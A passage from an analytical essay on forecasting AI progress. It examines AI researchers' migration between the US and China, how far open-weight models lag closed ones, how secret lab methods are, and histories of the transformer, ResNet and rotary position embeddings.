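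| Working outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

All four changes are larger than 10 points, so they are probably real. But the figures don't quite support the conclusion that Chinese researchers stopped going abroad.

The 2022 survey does not give the share of China-educated authors who worked in China, but we can estimate it by assuming that nearly everyone at a Chinese institution took a first degree in China. For 2019, this gives about 38% ($11/29$), close to the 37% that the tracker found. For 2022, it gives about 60% ($28/47$). However, China-educated authors working outside China were about 18% of all authors in 2019 ($29 - 11$) and 19% in 2022 ($47 - 28$). The conference accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022, so the number of these authors abroad probably grew.

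America's pull seems to have weakened more for researchers from countries other than China. Among authors at American institutions, the share with first degrees from outside the United States and China fell from 42% in 2019 to 25% in 2022. In 2019 nearly all Indian-educated authors had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth were working in India.

MacroPolo reports separately on the "most elite" researchers, who gave the conference's oral presentations. These figures are hard to compare over time because oral presentations were the top 0.5% of submissions in 2019 and roughly the top 2% in 2022.

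### Who stayed and who left

Sheehan, who worked on the first tracker, and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked at an American institution. They had since lived through visa delays, the pandemic and the China Initiative. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%.

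Only ten researchers left in six years, but one was Yang Zhilin, who took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot in 2023. Three years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the frontier when it was released. Retention rates give every researcher equal weight, but a single founder can affect where frontier models are built more than dozens of other researchers do.

All 100 had also already chosen America, so the study leaves out people who would have come ten years earlier but now stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang think the loss of these people is the larger risk to the United States.

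Their result is consistent with data from a much longer period. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019, using the addresses on their later papers. About 10% had left the country five years after graduating and 25% after 15 years. These rates have been stable for decades. Among those whose dissertations were on AI, between 20% and 30% left within 15 years.

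Shvadron and colleagues also estimated how much a country loses when a scientist leaves. American organisations make about 70% of the world's patent citations to the papers these scientists wrote before leaving, and about 50% of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The destination country's share rises from 2% to 10%. Having the scientist nearby helps companies use the work, but American companies still use far more of an emigrant's research than companies in the new country do. A country with strong industry gets much of the benefit of published science wherever the author lives.

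In the newest NeurIPS count, for 2025, Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors of accepted papers, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to AI World figures reported by KrASIA. Ranking by institution favours countries with a few very large institutions, so it doesn't show that China has overtaken the United States as a whole. But Chinese institutions held three of the top four places in 2025, after employing only 11% of authors in 2019.

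### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to look up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Their update (Hoover Institution, 2026) added the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4.

| DeepSeek's authors | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
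|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people in the first study with experience in the United States, 31 had spent just one year there and only nine had spent five or more. In the update, 70% of the people who had worked in more than one country ended up in China.

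The American figures may be too high. Zegart and Johnston's list of the authors' American institutions includes a children's hospital in Boston, a fuel cell manufacturer, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. These would be unusual employers for language model engineers. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex merged some authors' records with those of other scientists of the same name.

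Merged profiles would also distort the finding that authors with American experience are the most cited. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou has 200 citations, and a doctor of the same name in Boston has 4,000. A merged profile would show one person with 4,200 citations and American experience. If this happened often, authors with American experience would look more accomplished even if American training made no difference. The opposite error is also possible, since the catalogue would miss anyone who studied abroad without publishing there.

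Some of the people named on the papers were not researchers. The V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 who worked on business and compliance. The 31 people who are named on all of the first five papers are a better guide to who did the central work. By the 2026 update, ten of them had never worked or studied outside China.

Even with these errors, it seems clear that a laboratory can get close to the frontier with a staff trained mostly at home, in a country with heavy censorship and low researcher mobility. But most of the methods DeepSeek's staff used in V3 came from abroad, through published papers. DeepSeek needed other countries to publish their research much more than it needed its own staff to go abroad.

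### The fall in researchers moving to the United States

Stanford HAI's 2026 report measures the net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States, which is arrivals minus departures. Averaged over 12 months, it fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The report's highlights instead describe an 89% fall since 2017 in how many move to the United States, including a fall of 80% in a single year, which newspapers could easily take to mean that arrivals have almost stopped.

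The net flow of researchers can fall sharply while arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive each month and 900 leave, a net gain of 100. If arrivals then fall by 5% to 950 and departures rise by about 4% to 939, the net gain falls by 89%, to 11. The report doesn't give arrivals and departures separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The choice of base year matters less, because the fall to 26 is 89% from 2017, when the implied level was about 236, and 92% from the 2022 peak.

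The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors from visible work such as papers, datasets and models. They cover only talent outside China, so they can't show whether researchers who once would have moved to America now choose Beijing. They also leave out anyone whose work is secret.

The flow is small compared with the number of researchers in the United States, which the same report puts at 220,520. If the figures are monthly, as the 12-month average suggests, a net flow of 26 adds about 312 people a year, or 0.14% of that number. Three years at the 2022 peak rate would have added about 10,700 more people than three years at the 2025 rate, or 5% of the total.

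A wider definition gives a much larger inflow. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) puts the net inflow of foreign AI workers at 32,000 over three years, about 7% of an AI workforce of 488,000. This figure includes many people who never publish. It also covers only foreigners, so an American who moves to London doesn't reduce it. Both estimates could be right, because they measure different groups over different years.

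### What joint research is worth

Researchers who move abroad keep working with people in the country they left. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, analysed more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They found that China and the United States are each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. Among scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% of later papers had a co-author in the United States, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. The share was 57% just after the move and still about 36% a decade later.

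To measure the value of these links, AlShebli and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. They then compared citations in the first two years between joint papers and papers the same country led without a co-author from the other. They matched the papers by year, team size and kind of institution, because joint papers tend to have more authors, and papers led from China are more likely to come from a top institution when they have an American co-author.

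Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers received more citations when they had an American co-author. American-led papers had no citation advantage from a Chinese co-author in the first decade, but they had a significant one in the last five years of the data. The results were similar when AlShebli and colleagues compared papers with the same last author, which rules out the explanation that better laboratory heads collaborate more. The advantage was also larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science.

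Joint papers may still get more citations because they have two home audiences. AlShebli and colleagues tried to rule this out by ignoring citations from the lead author's country, and the advantage remained. But an American-led paper with a co-author in Beijing would still keep citations from the co-author's Chinese colleagues. Counting only citations from third countries would be a stricter test. Joint papers also got into the five leading AI conferences more often, which is some evidence that they are better, since reviewers there can't see the authors' names, but that comparison did not match joint papers with similar ones.

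They also found that China's papers with American partners had less impact than its papers with partners in Britain, Canada, Australia, India or South Korea, while America's most cited partnerships were with China. They cautiously suggest that the United States may have more to lose from a separation. China would have many other partners. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), which covers nearly two million AI papers published up to 2021, finds that China already rivals the United States and the European Union in the number of its international collaborations.

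### Whether talent flows lead or follow

If researchers move before good laboratories appear, their moves are an early sign of where those laboratories will be. If researchers instead follow money and existing laboratories, a forecaster could learn the same thing sooner from budgets.

Within the United States, researchers seem to move mostly for higher pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. As the gap widened, researchers moved increasingly into large established companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology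 firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The published record can therefore give a little advance notice of where researchers will go.

Moves between countries look similar. Sheehan and Zhuang think researchers are more willing to return to China now because Chinese companies have caught up. Five or ten years ago, there were few places there to do leading work. In the 1990s, South Korea and Taiwan were the most common Asian destinations for American-trained scientists, largely because of semiconductor scientists. China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s. That shift came about 20 years before DeepSeek's R1, but it's unclear whether emigration was an early signal, because Chinese research budgets were also rising fast over those years and nobody has separated the two.

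People can also help to create good laboratories. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that companies acquire know-how by hiring engineers from better-informed employers. Moonshot had a model close to the frontier three years after its founder's return. If that is typical, a senior researcher's move gives two or three years' notice of such a model, and only if investors fund the work. Forecasters who rely on survey data lose much of that time, since MacroPolo published its results for the December 2022 conference a year later.

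Where AI researchers train may be an earlier indicator of future breakthroughs than where they work. MacroPolo (2019) wrote in July that Beijing seemed to have recognised its failure to retain AI talent, and doubted that it could reverse the drain. By 2022 the share of NeurIPS authors working in China had more than doubled. The drain was real, but for forecasting it was more useful to know that 29% of the 2019 authors had a first degree from China, because the country could gain a great deal by keeping more of its own graduates. India also educated many of the 2019 authors but has not become a home of frontier laboratories, so where researchers train is an imperfect guide.

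### Reading a change in flows today

The fall in net migration of AI researchers to the United States should barely change a forecast for the next two or three years. Most of the researchers who will build the frontier models of that period are already in place, and even three years at the lower rate would leave the country with only about 5% fewer researchers than three years at the peak rate. The effect could be larger if the researchers it lost were unusually good, but the published figures don't measure researchers' quality.

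A fall in the number of foreign students takes years to affect laboratories, because someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 will typically join one in the early 2030s. Student numbers therefore matter little for forecasts of transformative AI before then, but they are one of the better long-range indicators for forecasts of it in the 2040s, especially if foreign students also start leaving after graduation.

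High retention in China will become harder to interpret because the travel curbs on leading AI staff would make retention look better even if more people wanted to leave. The curbs might also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming back. Returns are a better measure of whether China is attracting people, since the government can't order researchers abroad to come home.

Small groups of researchers are probably worth watching more closely than national totals. If several senior researchers left a leading laboratory for a competitor with enough computing power to use what they knew, a forecaster should shorten the competitor's expected lag. Their move to a university with no large cluster would be much weaker evidence, but the two moves would look identical in national statistics.

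## Laboratories that publish compared with those that do not

AI companies publish much less of what they know than they did in 2017, so an engineer who moves to a rival can bring valuable knowledge. The companies that stopped publishing lead the field, whereas they should have started to fall behind if publishing openly led to breakthroughs. This does not show that secrecy is the reason they lead.

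### How the leading companies became less open

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models, including the training data, the risks and the economic impact. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to second-last.

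Part of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. If the four averaged 20, the other nine averaged about 49, and adding the four would account for about half of the 18-point drop. The falls at Meta and Mistral are probably too large for the new indicators to explain. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

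The index covers more than publication openness. A company also earns points for disclosing its energy use, which would not help a rival build a model. The scores also do not closely track open weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have released some of the most influential open-weight models, yet Stanford HAI calls all three "quite opaque". IBM holds the record score of 95, but few people would name it as a likely source of the next frontier model.

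Companies also have a smaller presence at academic conferences than they once did. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, reports that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. The papers companies still publish have become better documented, possibly because companies now release mainly work that gives them no competitive edge. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) estimates that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020, while other researchers have engaged more with those papers.

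Google DeepMind changed its publication policy more visibly than most laboratories. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers. One researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." These accounts all rely on that one newspaper report, which used anonymous sources. Later complaints are more about speech than science, with staff in London objecting to legally binding limits on what they may say publicly about AI (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

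### Who leads, and by how much

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. The best open model trailed the leader by three points. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that in November the top three models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, all closed.

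A gap of three points means little by itself, so analysts convert it into time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) defines the lag as the number of days from when a closed model on sale first scored at least as high as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps results from different years on one scale.

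| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

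Kimi's lag grew from 64 days to 93 because the lag increases by a day every day until a better open model appears. Release-day figures therefore understate the average lag of open models. If a new open leader arrived every 120 days and was 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would climb from 64 to 184 days before each reset and average 124, or about four months. This may explain why Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months, while Raschka's latest release-day figure for the leading open model is about two.

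Mozilla uses a different method to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, which measures task length by the time people need and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length has doubled every 5.5 months, and at any given date it is about 1.74 times the length for open models. Closed models therefore had open models' present ability $5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4$ months earlier.

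In the same data, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but it would be rash to forecast that. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, so by its measure the gap has grown slightly. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

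### What distorts the lag

Raschka's rule measures an open model's lag from the first closed model that did at least as well. Closed models improve in jumps, so the lag can be short even when the gap in scores is large. If the best closed score goes from 100 to 130 in one day and an open model scores 101 two months later, its lag is two months, although it is 29 points behind the closed model it is compared with.

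Something like this seems to have happened with Llama 3.1. Its 71 days are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the research firm SemiAnalysis judges that no open model matched GPT-4o for about seven months, until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Both figures are defensible, but seven months is the better answer for a forecaster who wants to know how long a lead lasts.

The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or because the questions are all over the web, and a laboratory that wants attention for a free model has a strong reason to do well on famous tests. Closed laboratories have the same temptation, so the longer lag on private tests shows only that open models gain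 more from training on public questions, or that private tests happen to measure things open models do badly.

Open models are much closer to closed models in some skills than in others. Kimi K3 started in first place on a test in which developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. On expert office work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, according to Mozilla, so graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than the general average. A single number for the lag averages over these differences, so it may not apply to the skill that matters most for transformative AI.

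Analysts can also test only models they have access to. A company may finish a model months before selling it, and when Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026, only selected users could try it. Open laboratories delay too, so the two delays partly cancel:

$$\text{real lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{closed laboratory's delay} - \text{open laboratory's delay}$$

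If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 90 days before release and Moonshot had held Kimi for 30, the real lag in December would have been $93 + 90 - 30 = 153$ days instead of 93. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the delays were. These delays matter more than disagreements about benchmarks when forecasting who will first build a system, because laboratories may use their most important models internally long before release.

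Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. A developer sends a closed model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which costs far less than discovering how to produce them. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a laboratory has done this. Distillation makes the lag shorter than it would be from the follower's own research alone. A follower that relied on it could get close to the leader but would struggle to pass it. If the leader cut off access or stopped selling its best model, the lag would probably grow.

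### How much of the lead comes from company secrets

Closed laboratories might lead because they know things others don't, or because they have more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, adjusted for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

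$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, and the left-hand side turns it into log-odds, which keep rising as a score approaches 100%. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the starting level.

| Term | What it stands for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_c \log_{10} c_i$ | Training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 |
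| $\delta_t$ | Progress shared by all developers since the earliest of three periods | 0.69 by the last period |
| $\nu_j$ | Lasting advantage of company $j$ over small developers | From 0.28 (DeepSeek) to 1.41 (Microsoft, Nvidia) |
| $\varepsilon_i$ | Whatever else is particular to the model | Varies widely, even within one company |

Ten times the compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Shared progress was equivalent to $10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$ times as much compute, DeepSeek's advantage to 2.3 times and Microsoft's to about 60 times.

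Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among models. The company explained 14% to 18%, depending on whether they included every developer or only ten major ones, and 34% when they split the major developers' models by size. Almost half of the variation in the full sample was not explained by compute, date or company. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

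The other result, which concerns only the best models, attributes 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute. It compares the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the compute, which alone predicts a gain of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds only 0.3. The actual gain was smaller than the sum of these three terms because GPT-4.5 fell short of its predicted score by 1.3 more than Llama 2 did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute, and that secret techniques matter more for making small models cheap.

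The conclusion is plausible, but the 80% to 90% figure depends on compute estimates that look too high. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an outside estimate that works out at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. That is 40 times the top of the range Barnett gives for frontier models in 2025. If the true value were $10^{26}$, compute would predict a gain of about 1.7 out of 2.5, or two thirds.

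Mertens and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis without the estimated models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the top model of the last period. Compute still appears to dominate, contributing 1.5. (They give the total rise as 2.5, apparently copied from the GPT-4.5 comparison, but the two scores imply 1.8.) However, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek's technical report gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using all the parameters gives

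$$6 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is the figure in the study. Using only the active ones gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, or 18 times less. V3 would then have had only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute would explain roughly 0.5 of the rise of 1.8. Correcting every such model would change the other estimates too, so this is not a substitute result. But it does mean that the check doesn't support the headline. On these numbers DeepSeek got most of its improvement over Llama 2 from better methods and data, and it took most of those methods from other people's papers.

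"Secret sauce" is also a misleading name for the company term, which captures any lasting advantage, secret or not. The largest estimates are for Microsoft and Nvidia, which have both released the weights of many small models. The term includes gains from using "teacher models", so a company that distils a rival's model would appear to have a secret of its own. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI put their efficiency at 9 to 13 times that of small developers, but they are so imprecise that the true advantage could be zero.

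Among the 61 larger models from major developers, those three mostly closed companies rank highest, getting two to seven times as much from their compute as DeepSeek. But the study overstates V3's compute by a factor of 18. Correcting that error could reverse the order, as could better figures for the closed models, so the ranking is not reliable evidence that secrecy helps.

The data are also old. They end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Since the leading models of late 2026 are all reasoning models, the study explains how GPT-4.5 overtook Llama 2 better than it explains why Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

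### Whether secrecy makes leaders

Becoming more secretive has not reliably moved companies into the lead. Meta and Mistral disclosed much less in 2025 than in 2024, and neither has led since. Google DeepMind had restricted its papers by April 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported stalled models and missed deadlines there in August 2026. Two months later, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. If the publishing rules stayed the same throughout, they explain neither the slump nor the recovery.

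The opposite explanation is that leaders can succeed without sharing their models, while followers give theirs away to win users. The best evidence is that individual companies are open with some models and closed with others. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but not of its flagship GPT models, and Google released those of its small Gemma models but not of Gemini. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen family but sold the large Qwen3-Max only through an API. Each company made both decisions with the same staff and the same secrets, so its culture can't explain the difference, but each model's value to the company probably can.

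Followers do win users by releasing open weights. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks. Thirteen days later DeepSeek at least doubled its output prices, as a company might if it had used cheap access to win customers. However, OpenRouter's figures overstate how popular open models are, because they leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

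Amazon is a follower with a slightly different motive. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. A company in that position has little premium to lose by giving the model away. Amazon and Alibaba also rent out computers, so they can earn money when customers run a free model on their machines.

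But DeepMind is an exception to the idea that being ahead lets a laboratory keep its research secret. It restricted its papers when investors were worried that Google had already lost its early lead to OpenAI. Commercial stakes explain the decision better than rank does, because Google had by then tied its business to Gemini and a useful paper would have helped the rivals it was trying to catch.

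Secrecy about weights and secrecy about methods probably have different effects. If Anthropic released the weights of its best model, any cloud company could sell access to it, and the price would fall towards the cost of running it. Anthropic would then lose much of the income that pays for its next training run. Keeping weights private therefore helps a leader stay ahead by giving it more money for chips, even if its ideas are no better than anyone else's. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, similarly treats the long-run gap as more a matter of economics than ability. An earlier issue argues that open models make a task cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

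Keeping methods secret seems to give a laboratory less of an advantage. The open-weight releases in Raschka's table were roughly two to six months behind, so a paper that DeepMind holds back for six months will often appear after followers have reached the same scores. They may have rediscovered the method, learned it from a new hire, or found they could do without it. A secret method could still give a laboratory a large advantage if it speeds up the laboratory's own research, and public benchmarks would not show this until the company sold the result.

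A stronger test would record every company's disclosure, training compute and lag behind the frontier each quarter, then check whether a company's lag shrinks after it becomes more secretive while its compute stays on trend. With about a dozen companies and only a few changes of policy, the test could detect a very large effect of secrecy but not a modest one. Until someone runs it, a change in openness is more useful as a sign of how good a company thinks its models are. When a laboratory that has always released its weights keeps its newest model private, its managers probably think the model is good enough to sell, and a forecaster should raise their estimate of that laboratory a little. They should lower it again if independent testers find the model no closer to the frontier than the last one.

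## Case histories: the transformer, ResNet, rotary embeddings and reasoning models

Company- and country-level statistics don't show how a method gets from its inventors to the people who profit from it. The inventions below came from different mixes of open and closed research.

| Invention | Inventor | Place | What the inventor made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Google | United States | Method and code |
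| ResNet (2015) | Microsoft | Beijing | Method |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Zhuiyi Technology | Shenzhen | Method |
| Reasoning model o1 (2024) | OpenAI | United States | Test results and the general approach |
| Reasoning model R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Method and weights |

### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer to translate text. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one and extra chips were of limited help. A transformer processes all the words together. For each word it computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights:

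$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. In "the dog lost its ball", "its" can take most of its information from "dog".

The transformer's eight inventors did the work at Google, and the project seems to have been informal. Jakob Uszkoreit suggested replacing recurrent neural networks with attention, others joined in, and they listed their names in random order because they considered their contributions equal. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on a single machine. It beat the best earlier English-to-German system by more than two points on BLEU, the standard score for translation.

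Google disclosed practically everything a competitor would need to build a transformer, including the training schedule and the code, and OpenAI used the design within about a year. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the first GPT model, whose design "largely follows the original transformer work". They trained it to predict the next word in some 7,000 unpublished books, adapted it to 12 language tasks and set records on nine of them.

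Illia Polosukhin, one of the transformer's inventors, said Google began using transformers in Google Translate in 2018 and that they improved it massively, according to NBC Chicago. But the public took little notice of the technology until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

WIRED's *The Fateful Eight* (2024) reports that all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2024, one of them before the paper came out. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up, Character.ai, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google can't have been paying for the transformer itself, which anyone could use for free. Axios suggests that companies want such people for their judgment about which ideas to pursue and their experience running enormous experiments.

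Publishing the transformer helped OpenAI, but it doesn't fully explain why Google lost its lead, since Google had the same method, a head start and more than five years to build something like ChatGPT. Secrecy might not have lasted long either, given how many of the inventors left. I'd guess it would have extended Google's lead by a year or two at most, and Google would have lost the improvements that outsiders made to its design.

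### ResNet

The transformer contains an idea that came from Beijing. A neural network consists of layers, and adding layers should make it more capable, but before 2015 very deep networks were hard to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, added shortcuts. If a block of layers receives $x$ and computes $F(x)$, it passes on

$$x + F(x)$$

instead of $F(x)$ alone. A block with nothing useful to add then only has to output zero, which is easier than learning to copy its input. With these shortcuts, known as residual connections, the researchers trained a network of 152 layers, eight times as deep as a leading earlier design. A combination of such networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate of 3.57%.

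ResNet's four inventors worked at Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998. Matt Sheehan's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (MacroPolo, 2019) traces their careers. All four earned their first degrees and doctorates in China (Kaiming He's doctorate was from Hong Kong), and none appears to have lived or worked abroad before the paper. They published it about 18 months after China blocked the last of Google's services. So ResNet came from people with little international mobility, in a country with little information freedom.

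The laboratory was unusually open, though. It belonged to an American company, published in international venues and competed in a public contest. Its staff may also have had better access to foreign research than a typical Chinese university, although there is no direct evidence on this. ResNet therefore shows only that censorship need not stop an open laboratory inside the country, not that censorship doesn't matter. The country credited with the invention also depends on the counting method, since it is China by place of work and the United States by the employer's home country.

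Priority for residual learning is also disputed. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) traces the idea back further than ResNet. His Swiss laboratory had published a related design, the highway network, about seven months earlier.

Microsoft's team put the paper online immediately after winning the contest, and competitors adopted the method quickly, partly because it was one small addition to networks they already used. Google's transformer, published 18 months later, has a residual connection around every sub-layer. By 2017 DeepMind was using the technique in AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program. The paper has become the most cited of the century, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, according to Bela in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*.

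Microsoft's head start from ResNet was probably short. MacroPolo suggests that the company gained most from the laboratory's reputation among computer science graduates. All four of ResNet's inventors had left by 2019. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California and is now a professor at MIT who works part-time for Google DeepMind. Two others joined Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that the US government later put on a trade blacklist over surveillance in Xinjiang. The fourth co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing.

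Sheehan also asked what would have happened if the US government had made Microsoft close the laboratory in 2012. Two of the inventors had worked together for three years by then. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, or to Baidu, which founded a deep learning institute in 2013. He thinks either employer would probably have let them publish, but a Chinese military laboratory might not have. By this account, the employer's publishing policy mattered more for the spread of ResNet than the country they worked in.

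### Rotary position embeddings

Attention compares words without regard to their order, so a transformer needs another way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. They also tried letting the network learn its own patterns and got nearly the same results, which must have made the problem look fairly unimportant.

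Jianlin Su and five co-authors found a better way in 2021. Su worked for Zhuiyi Technology, a Shenzhen company that makes customer-service chatbots. Their method rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the word's position. In two dimensions, take a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, let $\alpha$ be the angle between them before rotation, and let $\theta$ be the rotation per position. The comparison then gives

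$$q \cdot k = |q|\,|k| \cos\big(\alpha + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

The positions appear only as $m-n$, the distance between the words. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, the rotation adds 20 degrees to the angle between the vectors for words at positions 5 and 3, and the same for words at positions 105 and 103. In practice the model splits each query and key into many pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed.

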